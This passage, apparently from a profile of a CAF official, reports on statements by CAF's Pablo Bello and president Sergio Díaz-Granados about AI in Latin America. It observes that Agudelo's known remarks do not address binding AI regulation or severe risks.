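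In 2026 other people spoke for CAF on AI. Maza (2026), in *La CAF analiza financiar data centers en la Argentina*, interviewed Pablo Bello, whom the newspaper La Nación calls the bank's "gerente de Transformación Digital" (manager of digital transformation). Bello said that Argentina had the infrastructure, talent and energy to benefit from AI. Because his title is similar to Agudelo's, it is less certain that Agudelo still led this work in August 2026. Bello could have replaced him, or could be his superior in a new management post.

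The following month, at CAF's forum in Santiago, executive president Sergio Díaz-Granados called for Latin American countries to coordinate their position on AI. According to News Millenium, he argued that no country in the region could influence the rules alone, and that the region should take part in decisions on data, computing power, standards, employment and security. He did not say what the rules should be. AI will also be a main subject at the bank's next forum, in Panama in January 2027.

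In his known statements, Agudelo takes no position on binding rules for AI, such as mandatory safety tests or limits on certain uses, and does not discuss severe risks, such as people losing control of advanced systems or using them to cause mass harm. His silence is not evidence that he opposes regulation or dismisses those risks. In the 2025 interview, CAF asked him how governments should adopt AI and what companies should do, and neither question required him to address regulation or severe risks.
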